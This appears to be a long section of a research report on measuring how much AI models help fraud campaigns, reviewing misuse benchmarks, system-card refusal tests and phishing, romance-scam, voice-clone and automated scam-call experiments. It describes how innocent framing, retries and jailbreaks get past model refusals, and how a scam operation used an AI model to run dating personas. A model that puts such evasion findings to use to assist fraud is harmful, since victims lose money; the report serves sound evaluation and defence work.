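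Developers also usually cannot see whether the victim paid. OpenAI's main evidence about Date Bait is what the scammers typed, which suggests income of thousands of dollars a day. OpenAI could not verify this, and staff in a scam centre may have reasons to exaggerate to their supervisors. OpenAI also thinks that the choice of distribution method, such as Date Bait's targeted advertisements, contributes significantly to a scam's success however much AI the scammers use. Usage records therefore help show which stages criminals want help with, but they do not measure uplift.

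This bias also affects DeepMind's basket, because it was built partly from the same kind of records. An evaluator who follows these records too closely will keep testing the stages where earlier models were already useful, and may be slow to notice when models become useful at a new stage.

### When the bottleneck moves

The dating studio shows how automating one stage can move the bottleneck to another. If a hired worker could write one message a minute for eight hours a day, the studio would have needed about 350 people working every day to match Claude's output. Once Claude was writing the messages, live video calls and social media follows became the harder part, because Claude couldn't do them and users wanted proof that they were talking to real people. The studio paid gig workers to do this and mixed them into the app at a ratio of roughly one person to three AI personas. An evaluator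 would now learn more about such an operation from a test of live video than from another test of written chat.

The invented hours for payment diversion show the same effect. In the next table, AI first cuts research time by 90%, then does the same for pretext and confirmation. The success rates do not change.

| Stage | Hours without AI | With cheap research | With cheap research, pretext and confirmation |
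|---|---|---|---|
| Research | 3,000 (54%) | 300 (10%) | 300 (29%) |
| Pretext | 900 (16%) | 900 (31%) | 90 (9%) |
| Contact | 180 (3%) | 180 (6%) | 180 (17%) |
| Confirmation | 1,170 (21%) | 1,170 (40%) | 117 (11%) |
| Approval | 70 (1%) | 70 (2%) | 70 (7%) |
| Movement | 280 (5%) | 280 (10%) | 280 (27%) |
| Total | 5,600 | 2,900 | 1,037 |

When research takes little time, confirmation becomes the most time-consuming stage. Once confirmation is also quick, contact takes 17% of the remaining hours and movement 27%, although neither has become any slower. An evaluator who had sensibly skipped first messages because they took only 3% of the time would now have to test them.

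Using models to handle replies may also change what fraudsters want from a first message. Lukošiūtė and Swanda cite researcher Cormac Herley's argument that scammers deliberately write implausible emails so that only the most gullible people reply. That makes sense when following up on each reply takes a person hours. If a model can do this at almost no cost, scammers have less reason to put off sceptical people, and a persuasive first message matters more.

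An estimate based on working hours can miss a hard limit on something else. If all three stages took little working time, a group that works 5,600 hours could attempt to defraud 5,400 companies and expect 91 thefts instead of 17. But about 150 payments would have to arrive in accounts it controls. If it has only enough accounts for 40 payments, it can expect 24 thefts, and further improvements in research or conversation won't raise that number. The evaluator should then ask whether AI helps the group get more accounts, for example by recruiting people to lend theirs, which the original tree doesn't include as a separate step.

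Defenders can also change which stage is the bottleneck. If most companies began calling suppliers back on a known number, confirmation would become the hardest stage again, even if a model could hold the conversation at little cost. The choice of tests therefore needs revising when defences change, when a new model does much better at some stage, or when a threat report describes a new use. Rerunning the inexpensive tests for each major model and recalculating a table like this one takes days rather than months, and it shows where the next 700 volunteers would be most useful. On the original figures, they should go to confirmation, which takes a fifth of the hours and is where 70% of the attempts that reach it fail.

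## Testing a model's assistance across a whole campaign

An evaluator can ask a model for help with every stage of a fraud for far less than it costs to recruit 700 volunteers. The UK's AI Security Institute has done this on a large scale. In the February 2026 study that supplied one of the stage lists above, Mai and colleagues concluded that "current risks from text-generation models are relatively minimal". The evidence supports this fairly well for 2025 models that give written advice to someone who makes little effort to get round their refusals, but it is much weaker on how much AI could add to a whole campaign.

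### How the test works

Mai and colleagues chose three crimes: romance scams, CEO impersonation and identity theft. They wrote a version of each for a person with few technical skills, a person who knows programming or security, and an organised group. Each of the nine versions has 12 prompts, with an opening question and a follow-up for each of the six stages. Police and policy experts checked that the sequences resembled real crimes.

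The researchers fixed all the prompts in advance, so the model's answer to one never changes the next. They also wrote each sequence twice. One set of prompts openly states a criminal purpose, while the other requests the same information with an innocent explanation. They ran both sets with no jailbreak and with two different ones. (A jailbreak is an instruction meant to make a model ignore its safety training.)

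The researchers tested the sequences on 14 models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Mistral, Meta and xAI, several at more than one reasoning setting. Two were "uncensored" models, retrained to stop refusing. This came to 1,674 sequences and 20,088 prompts. The researchers ran each one five times, producing about 100,000 responses.

A language model, GPT-4.1, was shown the earlier part of the conversation and graded the responses on two six-point scales. *Actionability* measures how close a response is to something a fraudster could use immediately, and *information access* measures how much it improves on an ordinary web search.

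| Level | Actionability | Information access |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | The model declines or gives no answer | The same |
| 2 | General points, not tailored to the request | Nothing a simple web search wouldn't find |
| 3 | Tailored drafts that need more work | Better organised than research by hand |
| 4 | Materials ready to use | Detailed guidance, including troubleshooting |
| 5 | A tool that does the task under supervision | New insights and hard-to-find details |
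| 6 | A tool that needs very little direction | Predictions of future developments |

To check the grader, the researchers compared its scores with those of human experts, on a measure where 1 is perfect agreement. On actionability, GPT-4.1 reached 0.72 with the experts, who reached 0.85 with one another. On information access the figures were 0.79 and 0.76, so there the model agreed with the experts about as well as they agreed among themselves. (The paper's list of limitations describes information access as the weaker of the two, which these figures don't bear out.)

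Even a fairly good grader can distort a small percentage. If GPT-4.1 wrongly gave a score of four to 2% of the weaker responses, about a third of the high actionability scores would be mistakes. Mai and colleagues acknowledge that some of these scores may be wrong.

### What the models provided

On actionability, 88.5% of responses scored one or two, and 5.6% scored four or above. On information access, 67.5% scored one or two, and 7.5% scored four or above.

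That leaves a quarter of all responses with a score of exactly three on information access, which means the model organises material more efficiently than a person could by hand. The AI Security Institute's *An evaluation framework for AI misuse in fraud and cybercrime*, a summary for general readers, equates the risk from most outputs with that of a basic internet search. That comparison fits two thirds of the responses. The other third could matter to a group like the invented one in the earlier example, which spends more than half its hours on research. If better-organised answers halved its research time, the group would save 27% of its total hours without receiving any ready-to-send documents.

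The scores for information access depended mostly on the choice of model and the framing of the request. According to the paper's regression coefficients, converted to odds ratios, an innocent framing multiplies the odds of a higher score by roughly 20, as does switching from the least helpful model to the most helpful. Changing the type of offender multiplies the odds by only about 1.2, and the jailbreaks had no detectable effect. The models therefore gave beginners and organised groups much the same answers. A beginner might still benefit less, because they may be unable to finish a rough draft or notice that it is bad.

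CEO impersonation, the crime closest to payment diversion, received the most help. Stating a criminal purpose made the most difference for identity theft, where the prompts were more technical. The average actionability score there was 1.17 with the purpose stated and 1.89 without it. The gap was smaller for the two crimes that depend on deceiving a person, and CEO impersonation averaged 1.62 even with the purpose stated. Mai and colleagues suggest that legitimate requests are harder to distinguish from harmful ones in this kind of work.

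The paper's numbers cast doubt on the AI Security Institute's statement that the high-scoring responses came almost entirely from downloadable models with weakened or missing safeguards. The two uncensored models scored four or above on actionability in 22.5% of cases, and on information access in 10.7%. If the researchers ran every model setting equally often, these two models produced only about one response in 15. They would then account for about a quarter of the high scores on actionability and a tenth of those on information access, and the other 12 models would account for the rest. When requests were framed innocently, Mistral Medium, which is not one of the uncensored models, had the highest average for information access.

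### How far the conclusion holds

The headline percentages are averages over all the models and both framings, whereas a fraudster can choose the most helpful model and hide the criminal purpose. More than half of the model settings were versions of Claude. One of these, Claude Sonnet 4.5, had the lowest average actionability with an innocent framing, at 1.45, compared with 3.26 for the uncensored version of Llama. With fewer versions of Claude and more uncensored models, the headline percentages would probably have been worse, even though fraudsters would have had the same tools available. For an attacker who can choose, the best available model is a better guide than the average one, and using it raises the estimate.

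Fixed prompts probably also understate how helpful the models are. A real user can rephrase a question, point out what is missing from a draft, or start a new conversation after a refusal. In the study, the refusal stays in the conversation as the sequence continues, which may make the model more cautious at later stages. Answers also varied between runs. One reasoning model refused a request in one run and gave technical details in another. If a usable answer comes 20% of the time and the tries are independent, a fraudster who asks five times has a 67% chance of getting at least one. The researchers could calculate a best-of-five score from the runs they already have.

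On the other hand, experts helped to write the questions. An inexperienced fraudster might not know what to ask, and would then get less help from the same model.

The results are also less precise than they look. The paper gives a range of 88.3% to 88.7% for the actionability figure, which is narrow because there were so many runs. But those runs used only 216 different prompts, and the regression doesn't account for differences between prompts, so another set of 216 could easily give a figure outside that range.

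The abstract describes the help as relative to a web-search baseline, but experts judged what a search would have found, and nobody in the study actually searched. This could bias the result either way. An expert who knows where to look may class something as easy to find when a beginner would never find it, so the study would underestimate uplift for beginners. But a response that is better than a web search may add nothing for a group that already has a good set of forged invoices. Settling this would require comparing people working with and without the model.

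The study covers only text, so it leaves out cloned voices and deepfake meetings. It also tested models as advisers. MLex's *UK testing finds text-based AI models offer little help for fraud, cybercrime* (2026) notes that the testing did not include agentic tools, which let a model take actions on a computer. Mai and colleagues attribute the scarcity of fives and sixes for actionability to the limits of current models, but the test may be part of the reason, since those scores require a working tool and a model answering 12 set questions has little opportunity to build one. The dating studio that used Claude to run thousands of personas shows how much a model can do in a role the test did not cover. These omissions make the study's estimate too low for AI as a whole, though perhaps not for text advice.

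Because no one in the study tried to deceive anybody, a score of four means only that the material looks ready to use. Whether a message deceives an accounts clerk also depends on how suspicious or busy the clerk is, so a polished message may fail and a rough one may succeed. The published summary of the scales doesn't mention checking whether the information is correct, and the older models that Lukošiūtė and Swanda tested were often wrong. Counting wrong answers as failures would lower the estimate. But the model also gets no credit for skill in conversation, because it never has to talk to a target.

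The hardest problem is that the scores mix refusal with inability. The 88.5% figure combines responses where the model declined with responses where it could offer only generalities.

The only direct evidence about ability without refusals comes from the two uncensored models, which are small, with 8 billion and 24 billion parameters. The AI Security Institute's conclusion that safety training, "not capability level", determines the risk is too strong. It is based on larger and newer models not scoring higher, but the strongest models refused much of the time, so their extra ability had little chance to affect their scores. Results from two small models also cannot establish what would happen if a much stronger one stopped refusing. The 22.5% is best read as a rough lower bound for unrestricted models of the current generation.

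An evaluator can at least record why each attempt failed. In *The Anatomy of Conversational Scams*, Yuan, Zhang and colleagues (2026) had one model play a scammer and another play the victim. Failures often occurred because a model refused on safety grounds or slipped out of its role. These two kinds of failure support different forecasts, because better safeguards would increase refusals, while a more capable model might stay in its role.

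### Tests of newer models

All 14 models date from 2025 or earlier. Developers have since published tests of newer ones, usually in a system card, the report that accompanies a model's release. Anthropic's cards describe a method that fixes one weakness of the institute's test. Anthropic's policy experts write a description of a user with a harmful aim, and a Claude model plays that user, adapting its messages to the answers it gets. Anthropic reports the share of conversations in which the tested model behaved appropriately throughout.

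One of these conversations was a romance scam. In its summary for Claude Opus 4.7, released in April 2026, Anthropic (2026) reports that the model helped with an ordinary dating profile, then refused three differently worded requests to help invent a false identity. By the third, it was explaining how the requests had escalated. But Opus 4.7 also accepted plausible explanations more readily than the model before it. This is a single example chosen by the developer, so it illustrates how the test works but is weak evidence of how often the model would refuse.

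Anthropic's *System Card* (September 2026) covers Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, two versions of one model with different safeguards. When asked a single harmful question, the model responded harmlessly 94.7% of the time without standing instructions and 99.5% of the time with the instructions Anthropic uses in its own chat service, so it failed more than ten times as often without instructions. These figures combine 16 policy areas and do not measure fraud separately. In longer conversations, reviewers found that the model sometimes helped before establishing what the user wanted, and sometimes relaxed a limit it had already set.

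Framing has remained a weakness. Anthropic reported in its July card for Claude Opus 5 that failures in several areas were concentrated in requests that looked harmless. This agrees with the institute's finding and extends it to a newer model and a user who adapts.

The closest published figures for agents come from 112 harmful tasks on a computer in a closed test environment. The tasks involve surveillance and collecting personal data, harmful content, and abuse at scale, so they overlap with the research stage of a fraud and with attempts to reach more targets. Anthropic's October summary (2026) reports refusal rates of 79.5% for Claude Opus 5.5 and 87.5% for Claude Mythos 5.1, both tested without the extra safeguards in Anthropic's products. Opus 5.5 therefore completed at most about a fifth of the tasks, since it may have failed some that it did not refuse.

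These tests all measure safeguards. To measure ability, a developer can test a "helpful-only" version of the model, which has no safeguards. Anthropic did this for online influence campaigns, and the helpful-only version of Mythos 5.1 scored in the range that the company associates with its second tier of harmful manipulation. The company called the result inconclusive because the targets were simulated and the test seemed too easy to distinguish between strong models. The same approach would suit fraud, with a frontier model in place of the institute's two small uncensored models.

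### What an attack tree would add

Neither the institute's paper nor its appendices report scores by stage, and the regression has no term for stage. The institute could calculate these scores, since every response belongs to a known stage and each stage has nearly 17,000 graded responses, although the responses for each stage come from only 36 different prompts.

The missing stage scores matter because very different models can have the same pooled score. Suppose two models each give usable help in 10% of responses, but one does so equally often at all six stages, while the other does so 60% of the time at one stage and never at the rest. A fraudster who can handle everything except that one stage would find the second model far more useful. The institute's stages would also need some rearranging to fit the payment-diversion tree.

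The grades can't go directly into an attack tree because they are only ranks. A four is not twice as good as a two, so multiplying grades is meaningless. An evaluator first has to convert each grade into a probability or a number of hours, for instance by measuring what share of level-four documents a panel of finance staff accepts as genuine.

How the results combine depends on who does the work. If a model runs the whole campaign alone, one very weak stage makes the whole campaign likely to fail. If a person runs the campaign, they will use the model only where it does better than they would, so the evaluator changes only the values of those leaves. In the payment-diversion tree, raising the success rate of the pretext stage from 0.80 to 0.95 raises the chance of success at the root from 1.7% to 2.0%. The same increase of 0.15 at confirmation, from 0.30 to 0.45, raises it to 2.5%.

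A fraudster can also use a different model for each stage, as the dating studio did for different parts of its work. The right value for a leaf is then the best score that any available model achieves on it, and the campaign may do better than any one model's scores would suggest. Hacking tests provide some evidence of this. Anthropic describes ten sessions in which outside testers gave Fable 5.1 small, harmless-looking pieces of a task without revealing the aim. Four sessions produced a working exploit, and in each of them a weaker second model supplied the critical parts. Anthropic expects that weaker models could have done about as well unaided, in which case mixing the models added nothing. An evaluator would have to run the weaker model by itself to find out.

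The remaining change is to pass the output of one stage to the next. With fixed prompts, a question about the pretext cannot refer to what the model found out about the target, so an error in the research doesn't affect later stages. If the model has to continue from its own work, errors carry through as they would in a real campaign, but few attempts reach the last stage. With a 50% pass rate at each stage, about 31 of 1,000 attempts reach the sixth. Starting each stage from a prepared file keeps enough attempts at every stage, but hides how bad research affects a later conversation. An evaluator could use prepared files for most runs and let a smaller number continue from their own output, to see whether success rates at the later stages differ.

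## Experiments on target research and first messages

A grader can judge whether a phishing email looks ready to use, but only recipients' responses can show whether it works. Several research groups have therefore sent AI-written emails with harmless links to real people and counted the clicks. *A Large-Scale Study of Personalized Phishing using Large Language Models* (Czybik, Kouam and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest experiment with personalised emails, which covered all 7,741 employees of a German university.

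### The university experiment

The researchers' program started with only an email address, which it searched for on the web. Small language models turned the first five results into a profile, chose a suitable sender from a list of invented senders and wrote an email, typically an invitation to a conference or a collaboration.

The search found public information on 4,010 employees, and most of them received one of these emails. A random 100 instead received an email written by a senior security researcher, who spent five minutes reading five web pages about each person and two minutes writing. Everyone else, including all 3,731 employees with no public information, received either a generic password-reset notice that people had written for earlier training or a generic survey invitation that GPT-4o wrote.

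| Email | Delivered | Clicks | Click rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Personalised, by AI | 3,177 | 330 | 10.4% |
| Personalised, by a person | 99 | 24 | 24.2% |
| Generic, by AI | 1,735 | 65 | 3.7% |
| Generic, by a person | 1,918 | 79 | 4.1% |

(The paper gives 10.0% for the first row, which is the share of emails sent, not delivered.)

In Czybik and colleagues' experiment, AI personalisation multiplied the click rate by about 1.8 among employees with public information (95% confidence interval roughly 1.25 to 2.5). The comparison group was a random 600 of these employees who were sent generic emails, and 32 of the 547 who received one clicked (5.9%). Czybik and colleagues conclude that personalisation almost triples the click rate, which overstates the effect because most of their generic emails went to people with no public information, who clicked less. The difference between the personalised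 emails and the AI-written generic email alone (18 clicks from 264) falls just short of statistical significance.

About 12% of employees clicked on emails written from short or medium-length profiles, but only 6.3% clicked on those written from the longest profiles. The researchers found that when the models had more material, they paraphrased more and kept fewer concrete details. The emails are a likelier explanation for the lower click rate than greater caution among people with long profiles, who clicked on generic emails exactly as often as people with short profiles did (10 of 183 in both groups).

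Staff did not give individual consent, because the emails were part of the university's compulsory security training. The administration, the elected staff council and the data protection officers approved the plan. Staff received a warning beforehand, without exact dates, and an explanation afterwards. The researchers read every email before sending it and removed four. They recorded clicks anonymously so that nobody could face punishment, but this also meant that nobody could withdraw.

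### Older volunteers and students

For *Can AI Models be Jailbroken to Phish Elderly Victims?*, Heiding and Lermen (2025) recruited 108 older people through two organisations in California. The volunteers agreed to join a study of email behaviour, and each received one to three emails written by AI models. An ethics board approved the study, and anyone who clicked went straight to a page explaining it. Twelve people, or 11%, clicked on at least one email. The researchers sent 268 emails, so the rate per email was 4.5%. The study had no control group, so it shows that AI-written emails can deceive older people but not that they do so more often than other emails.

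*Evaluating Large Language Models' Capability to Launch Fully Automated Spear Phishing Campaigns* (Heiding, Lermen and colleagues, 2024) reports an earlier experiment with 101 people, recruited around universities and randomly divided into four groups. Emails that AI researched and wrote without human help got clicks from 54% of recipients, the same as an email by human experts. AI emails with some human editing got 56%, and a control message got 12%. The participants had signed up for "targeted marketing emails" and learned the real purpose afterwards, a plan an ethics board had approved.

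In 2024 this was notable evidence that AI could match experts. The comparison with the control is less informative, because the control was ordinary spam that the researchers had reworded until email programs accepted it. It differed from the AI emails in research, wording and what it offered. Each group also had only about 25 people, so the true click rate for the AI emails could be anywhere from about 35% to 71%. The journal version, *Evaluating large language models' ability to automate spear phishing* (Heiding, Lermen and colleagues, 2026), adds that 11 of the 24 expert emails had a link-formatting error, and 72% of their recipients clicked. The click rate for the correctly formatted expert emails was about 38%.

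### Separating research from wording

Researching the target and getting a response are different leaves in the payment-diversion tree, so an evaluator needs to know which one AI has improved. Most of these comparisons vary both at once. Two studies from Brigham Young University come closer to varying one at a time, though they measure what people say they would do.

In *Engineered Persuasion*, Francia, Hansen and colleagues (2026) varied the information used for the emails but had GPT-4o write all of them. They asked 180 American workers for details of their jobs and generated roughly eight emails for each person. The participants had consented and knew that the emails were simulated phishing.

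| Information given to GPT-4o | Would open the link |
|---|---|
| Workplace only | 31.9% |
| Plus name and job title | 36.4% |
| Plus responsibilities | 36.3% |
| Plus a coworker and a shared project | 43.0% |

Because the participants supplied the facts themselves, the rise of about a third measures the effect of accurate research, not an AI system's ability to do it. Wrong details made people suspicious, as when an email asked for lesson plans from someone who doesn't write any. Among people who would not open the link, the share who would report the email fell from 37% to 28% as the detail increased. In a real company, fewer reports could give a fraudster more time before anyone raised the alarm.

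The other study compared writers who had the same information. In *Assessing AI-Generated vs. Human-Authored Spear Phishing SMS Attacks*, Francia, Hansen and colleagues (2024) had 25 consenting people each rank 12 text messages, six by GPT-4 and six by students working quickly from the same prompts. The participants said they would click on 28.0% of GPT-4's messages and 21.3% of the students'. The confidence interval for the difference runs from 2.9 points in the students' favour to 16.3 points in GPT-4's, so the study can't establish which writer was better.

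KSL's local news report *AI is making spear phishing scams more successful, BYU research finds* described the 28% as how often AI messages "fooled people", although the participants were sorting printed cards. KSL also reported that messages mentioning a coworker were 2.3 times more likely to get a click. That figure appears to be an odds ratio from the email study, in which the stated click rate rose by a factor of only 1.35. An evaluator who multiplied a leaf's probability by 2.3 would greatly exaggerate the effect.

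The university experiment provides some evidence from real clicks. Its generic emails involved no research on individuals, and the AI-written one did no better than the human-written one, although the two had different subjects. For the personalised emails, the human writer had the same information as the models but got more than twice the click rate. Some of that advantage may come from the human reading the web pages better, since Czybik and colleagues consider profile quality their system's main weakness. In a small trial with people who had consented, ChatGPT produced better profiles than the small models had.

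Researching each target may also add little when one offer suits everyone. The experts in the 2024 experiment sent their whole group the same invitation to join a research project, and it did as well as AI emails based on individual profiles.

The studies suggest that good research raises the response rate by between a third and four fifths. They give no sound evidence that AI's wording is more effective than a competent person's. The studies used GPT-4, GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and other models that are now well behind the best available, and current models may do better at both research and wording.

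### Why the rates differ so much

Click rates depend heavily on who receives the email and what it offers. Students and researchers have good reason to open an invitation to a research project, and one participant in the 2024 experiment was looking for a job in the field the email mentioned. The German university's staff had regular training, and in two exercises in 2024 only 5.3% and 7.0% of them had clicked.

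What people know about a study can raise or lower the rate. The university staff had just read a warning about phishing, which probably made them more careful. Heiding and Lermen suspect that their volunteers, who received several emails within a few days, were also more careful. The students were expecting marketing emails from researchers, so clicking may have seemed harmless.

Spam filtering also matters. The German university let the study's emails bypass its filter, but this probably made little difference, since the filter flagged only one of 3,949 emails when the researchers tested it on them. A stricter filter might have stopped nearly all of the emails in the 2024 experiment. When Heiding and colleagues asked Claude 3.5 Sonnet to assess the 51 AI-written emails from their study, it rated all of them as suspicious.

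Researchers also count success differently. The 11% for older people is a rate per person over several emails, while the university's 10.4% is a rate per email. Only 60 of the 101 participants in the 2024 experiment clicked or claimed their gift card within a week, so the rate among those who read their email may have been above 54%.

Stated intentions also differ from measured behaviour. In the survey of American workers, 32% said they would open even the least personalised email, about three times the rate at which university staff actually clicked on personalised ones. *Context-Aware Spear Phishing* (2026) also relies on people's ratings of emails, because sending personalised phishing to real targets raises serious ethical concerns. Ratings can help an evaluator compare two messages, but they should not go into a tree as success rates.

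### From a click to a loss

None of these experiments measured payments. Heiding and colleagues found no credible estimate of how often a click earns a fraudster money, so they borrowed the rates at which visitors to legitimate websites become customers. These range from 0.6% for real estate to 7.9% for food and drink, with a median of 2.35%. At a 10.4% click rate, they imply 6 to 82 paying victims per 10,000 delivered emails. The assumed income of $136 per victim is about a thousandth of the average loss the FBI records for business email compromise.

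Someone else can also stop a scam after the target clicks. One of the older people who clicked, an 85-year-old retired physician, told the researchers that he had recently almost lost money in a real scam, but his bank had declined the transaction.

The university's 10% click rate is the most defensible published figure for a first message from an unfamiliar outside sender, with the human writer's 24% as a high case. The 10% comes from a large sample and measures real clicks on unrequested emails at a workplace. The 54% from 2024 is a poor choice because the groups were small and participants had signed up to receive emails.

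Even the 10% rate is only a stand-in for the look-alike sender leaf, which requires the person who handles an invoice to respond to a supposed supplier rather than open a conference invitation. The rate also applies only to the 52% of the university's staff for whom public information was available.

The 10.4% already includes failures of research and pretext, because the program sent emails based on poor profiles as well as good ones. An evaluator who uses it should therefore set those two leaves to 1. For a fraudster with no access to a mailbox, the probability at the root is then

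0.104 × 0.30 × 0.40 × 0.60 = 0.0075,

or 0.75%. Leaving research at 0.90 and pretext at 0.80 would count the same failures twice and give 0.54%.

No published number fits the attack tree's research leaf. The program in the 2024 experiment produced accurate and sufficient profiles for 88% of participants, but participants had already told the researchers where they studied or worked. None of the experiments tested whether a model can identify a company's supplier, an invoice the company expects and the employee who handles it.

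The uplift from AI personalisation depends on what it is compared with. AI-personalised emails got about 1.8 times as many clicks as generic emails, but fewer than half as many as emails from a skilled person who spends seven minutes on each target.

### Cost per message

The university's 4,010 AI emails cost about $120 to research and write, or $0.03 each, mostly for computing. Seven minutes of a person's time costs $4.03 at the average American wage Heiding and colleagues use ($34.55 an hour) and $0.26 at their world average ($2.25 an hour). The next table shows what $120 buys, using click rates per email sent.

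| Writer | Emails for $120 | Click rate | Expected clicks |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI | 4,010 | 10% | 400 |
| Person at the average US wage | 30 | 24% | 7 |
| Person at the average world wage | 457 | 24% | 110 |

Each AI email is less than half as likely to succeed, but the AI emails produce about four to 57 times as many clicks for the same money. A test that measured only success per message would show AI making this attacker less effective. AI's cost advantage is smaller where labour is cheap, as it presumably is in many scam centres.

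Most of the time AI saves is in researching targets. Heiding and colleagues did their program's work by hand for four targets and needed about 23 minutes per target to gather information and 10 to write the email. The program did both for about four cents. Heiding and colleagues estimate that AI can make phishing up to 50 times more profitable, but acknowledge that their calculation leaves out the time needed to turn a click into money.

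Heiding and colleagues estimate that developing their own program took 260 hours, worth about $16,000. On their assumptions, a group paying the world average wage would have to target between 2,832 and 45,860 people to recover that cost, depending on how often a click earns money. AI personalisation is therefore profitable mainly for groups that target many people, unless they can get the program from someone else.

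A group can also run out of people worth targeting. At the German university, $120 was enough to cover everyone with public information, so spending another $120 would have meant messaging the same people again or moving to another institution. Conversation also remains a bottleneck, because following up 400 responses by hand would take 2,000 hours at the five hours per confirmation assumed earlier.

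## Experiments on sustained conversation, channel switching and payment

The click experiments stop before the stage where a target has replied and someone has to keep up the deception. Gressel, Pankajakshan and colleagues (2025), in *Love, Lies, and Language Models*, tested whether a model could keep it up for a week. They studied romance-baiting, in which a fraudster spends weeks or months building a friendship or romance and then steers the victim into a fake investment.

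### The romance-scam experiment

The researchers recruited 36 volunteers, mainly from one university's community. Four took part only in a pilot and ten withdrew, which left 22. These participants understood the study to be about how people form relationships online. Each exchanged WhatsApp messages with two partners for at least 15 minutes a day per partner over seven days. One partner was a person from the university with six hours of training. The other was a program built on Claude 3.7 Sonnet and GPT-4o that broke its messages into short bursts, added typing errors and waited before replying. Both partners followed a seven-day plan adapted from real scam playbooks, but kept the conversation platonic.

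The volunteers did not know that one partner was an AI system. An ethics board approved the deception, and the researchers screened volunteers for distress, monitored the chats and debriefed them afterwards. A few volunteers had doubts during the week, but nearly all of them decided that the partner was human. They also accepted its excuses when it forgot a name. Once told that one partner was an AI system, 20 of the 22 identified it correctly. Gressel and colleagues plausibly attribute this to hindsight, but the result also suggests that the two partners had noticeably different styles.

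At the end, the volunteers rated each partner on three established questionnaires about trust and felt connection. The AI partner had a higher average score across the three (p = 0.007). The gap was clearest for emotional trust and was not statistically significant for reliability or for trust in online communication. Volunteers also sent 70% to 80% of their messages to the AI partner.

On the seventh day, each partner asked the volunteer to install a harmless app. Of the 22 volunteers, 10 (46%) did so for the AI partner and 4 (18%) for the human. Gressel and colleagues call the difference significant. But every volunteer received both requests, so the strength of the evidence depends on how many installed both apps. On a standard test for paired results, the difference is significant at the usual 5% level only if all four people who installed the human's app also installed the AI's.

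The partners also recommended different apps, the human a puzzle app and the AI a productivity app, each with its own pretext, so some volunteers may simply have preferred the productivity app. Assigning the apps to the partners at random would have controlled for this.

The human operators were not professional scammers, and they did the chatting as part of their regular jobs. Gressel and colleagues acknowledge that someone with months of practice might have done better, but both models are also now well behind the best available. The experiment is good evidence that a model can sustain a false identity for a week and win at least as much trust as a briefly trained person, but it doesn't show that the model would outperform an experienced fraudster.

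### What a harmless request shows about money

Victims of this kind of fraud often have to install the fake investment platform before sending any money. The 46% figure therefore comes close to measuring an actual leaf of the attack tree, though under easier conditions than in a real fraud, because the volunteers had agreed to talk every day and most real targets drop out early.

The share of targets who would have sent money is probably far below the 46% who complied with the request to install a free app. An app can be deleted, whereas a request for savings gives the target a reason to ask a relative or look up the platform. Gressel and colleagues say their rates reflect trust and do not predict financial loss.

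The ratio between the two partners may not carry over to requests for money either. Suppose five people in a hundred would send savings to an online friend, and those five would trust either partner. The AI would then have no advantage in getting money, despite its large advantage with the app. Its advantage could also be larger for money, if emotional trust matters more when the stakes are high.

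Criminals seem to treat building trust and getting the money as different jobs. Gressel and colleagues interviewed 145 people from inside scam operations, most of them trafficking survivors who had been forced to work there. In one operation in Myanmar with about 300 staff, 87% handled first contact and trust-building. Senior specialists then took over to get the money, and the researchers expect people to keep that job even if models take over the rest. All 34 insiders interviewed from late 2024 onwards reported daily use of ChatGPT, mostly for translating, polishing and drafting messages. None described a fully automated conversation stage, partly because trafficked labour was still cheaper than a model.

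The most realistic campaign for an evaluator to test may therefore be one where a model builds trust and a human specialist asks for the payment. The evaluator then also needs to test the handover, because the specialist has to keep playing a character the target already knows.

### Cloned voices

A fraudster on the phone may need just to sound human or to sound like a particular person. A clerk who has never spoken to a supplier can't compare the caller's voice with the supplier's, so any convincing voice will do. Impersonating the clerk's own boss is harder because the clerk knows the boss's voice.

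Two large studies tested whether listeners mistake a voice clone for the person it imitates. In *People are poorly equipped to detect AI-powered voice clones*, Barrington, Cooper and Farid (2025) cloned 220 volunteers' voices with a commercial service and played pairs of clips to 304 listeners. In *VIPBench*, Tang and Groh (2026) did the same with 100 public figures and 1,290 listeners. The table gives the share of pairs that listeners judged to come from the same person.

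| Pair of recordings | Barrington and colleagues (median listener) | Tang and Groh (average) |
|---|---|---|
| Two real recordings of one person | 100% | 69% |
| A real recording and a clone of the same person | 83% | 59% |
| Real recordings of two different people | 11% | 26% |

The figures for clones differ widely, but so do the figures for real recordings. Tang and Groh took their real recordings from separate interviews and podcasts, and a person's voice varies from one occasion to another. In their study, clones scored only ten percentage points lower than real recordings. An evaluator who reported only the 59% would make cloning look much less effective than it is.

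Most of these listeners did not know the speakers well. *Voice clones sound realistic but not (yet) hyperrealistic* notes that a clone may be less convincing to someone who does, such as a friend or partner. A finance director who talks to the chief executive every week presumably falls between these two groups, and neither study covers that case.

Detecting that a voice is artificial is a separate task. In another part of Barrington and colleagues' study, 300 listeners classified single clips and were right about 61% of the AI voices and 67% of the real ones. *Can You Tell It's AI?* (Bhatti, Ahtisham and colleagues, 2026) used the openings of scam calls and found that listeners were right 37.5% of the time, which is worse than guessing. But it had 22 listeners, two AI voices and two human speakers, so the result may mostly reflect those four voices. *Human detection of AI-generated faces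 and voices is not domain-general* (Ivory, McGettigan and colleagues, 2026) found that people did significantly better than chance. Short training may not help much. Listeners in *Short-Term Perceptual Training Modulates Neural Responses to Deepfake Speech* got no better at telling the voices apart, although their brain responses changed.

Participants in these detection studies were told to listen for a fake. An accounts clerk on the phone is thinking about the invoice, so people are probably worse at detecting fakes in real calls.

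### Automated scam calls

Figueiredo, Carvalho and colleagues (2024), in *On the Feasibility of Fully AI-automated Vishing Attacks*, tested whole conversations. They paid 240 people to play a secretary at an invented company and take three phone calls each from a program built on GPT-4 Turbo. In one of the calls, the program tried to obtain a made-up secret, such as a password or the chief executive's direct number. The participants did not know that the callers were automated or that one was hostile. The researchers divided the participants into four groups of 60 and gave each group a stronger warning than the last.

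| Instructions to the group | Disclosed the secret | Refused | Deferred the request |
|---|---|---|---|
| Be professional | 46 | 6 | 6 |
| Do not give confidential information to unknown callers | 35 | 5 | 16 |
| The same, with examples | 23 | 25 | 11 |
| The company has suffered attacks by phone | 20 | 25 | 15 |

(The few remaining calls failed for technical reasons, or the participant gave a false answer.)

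Overall, 52% of participants disclosed the secret. The rate fell from 77% with no warning to 33% with the strongest warning. Each success cost between $0.50 and $1.16. The experiment had no human callers for comparison, so it measures capability and not uplift. Participants also had nothing to lose, and following instructions for a paid role may have made some more obliging or more careful than they would be at work.

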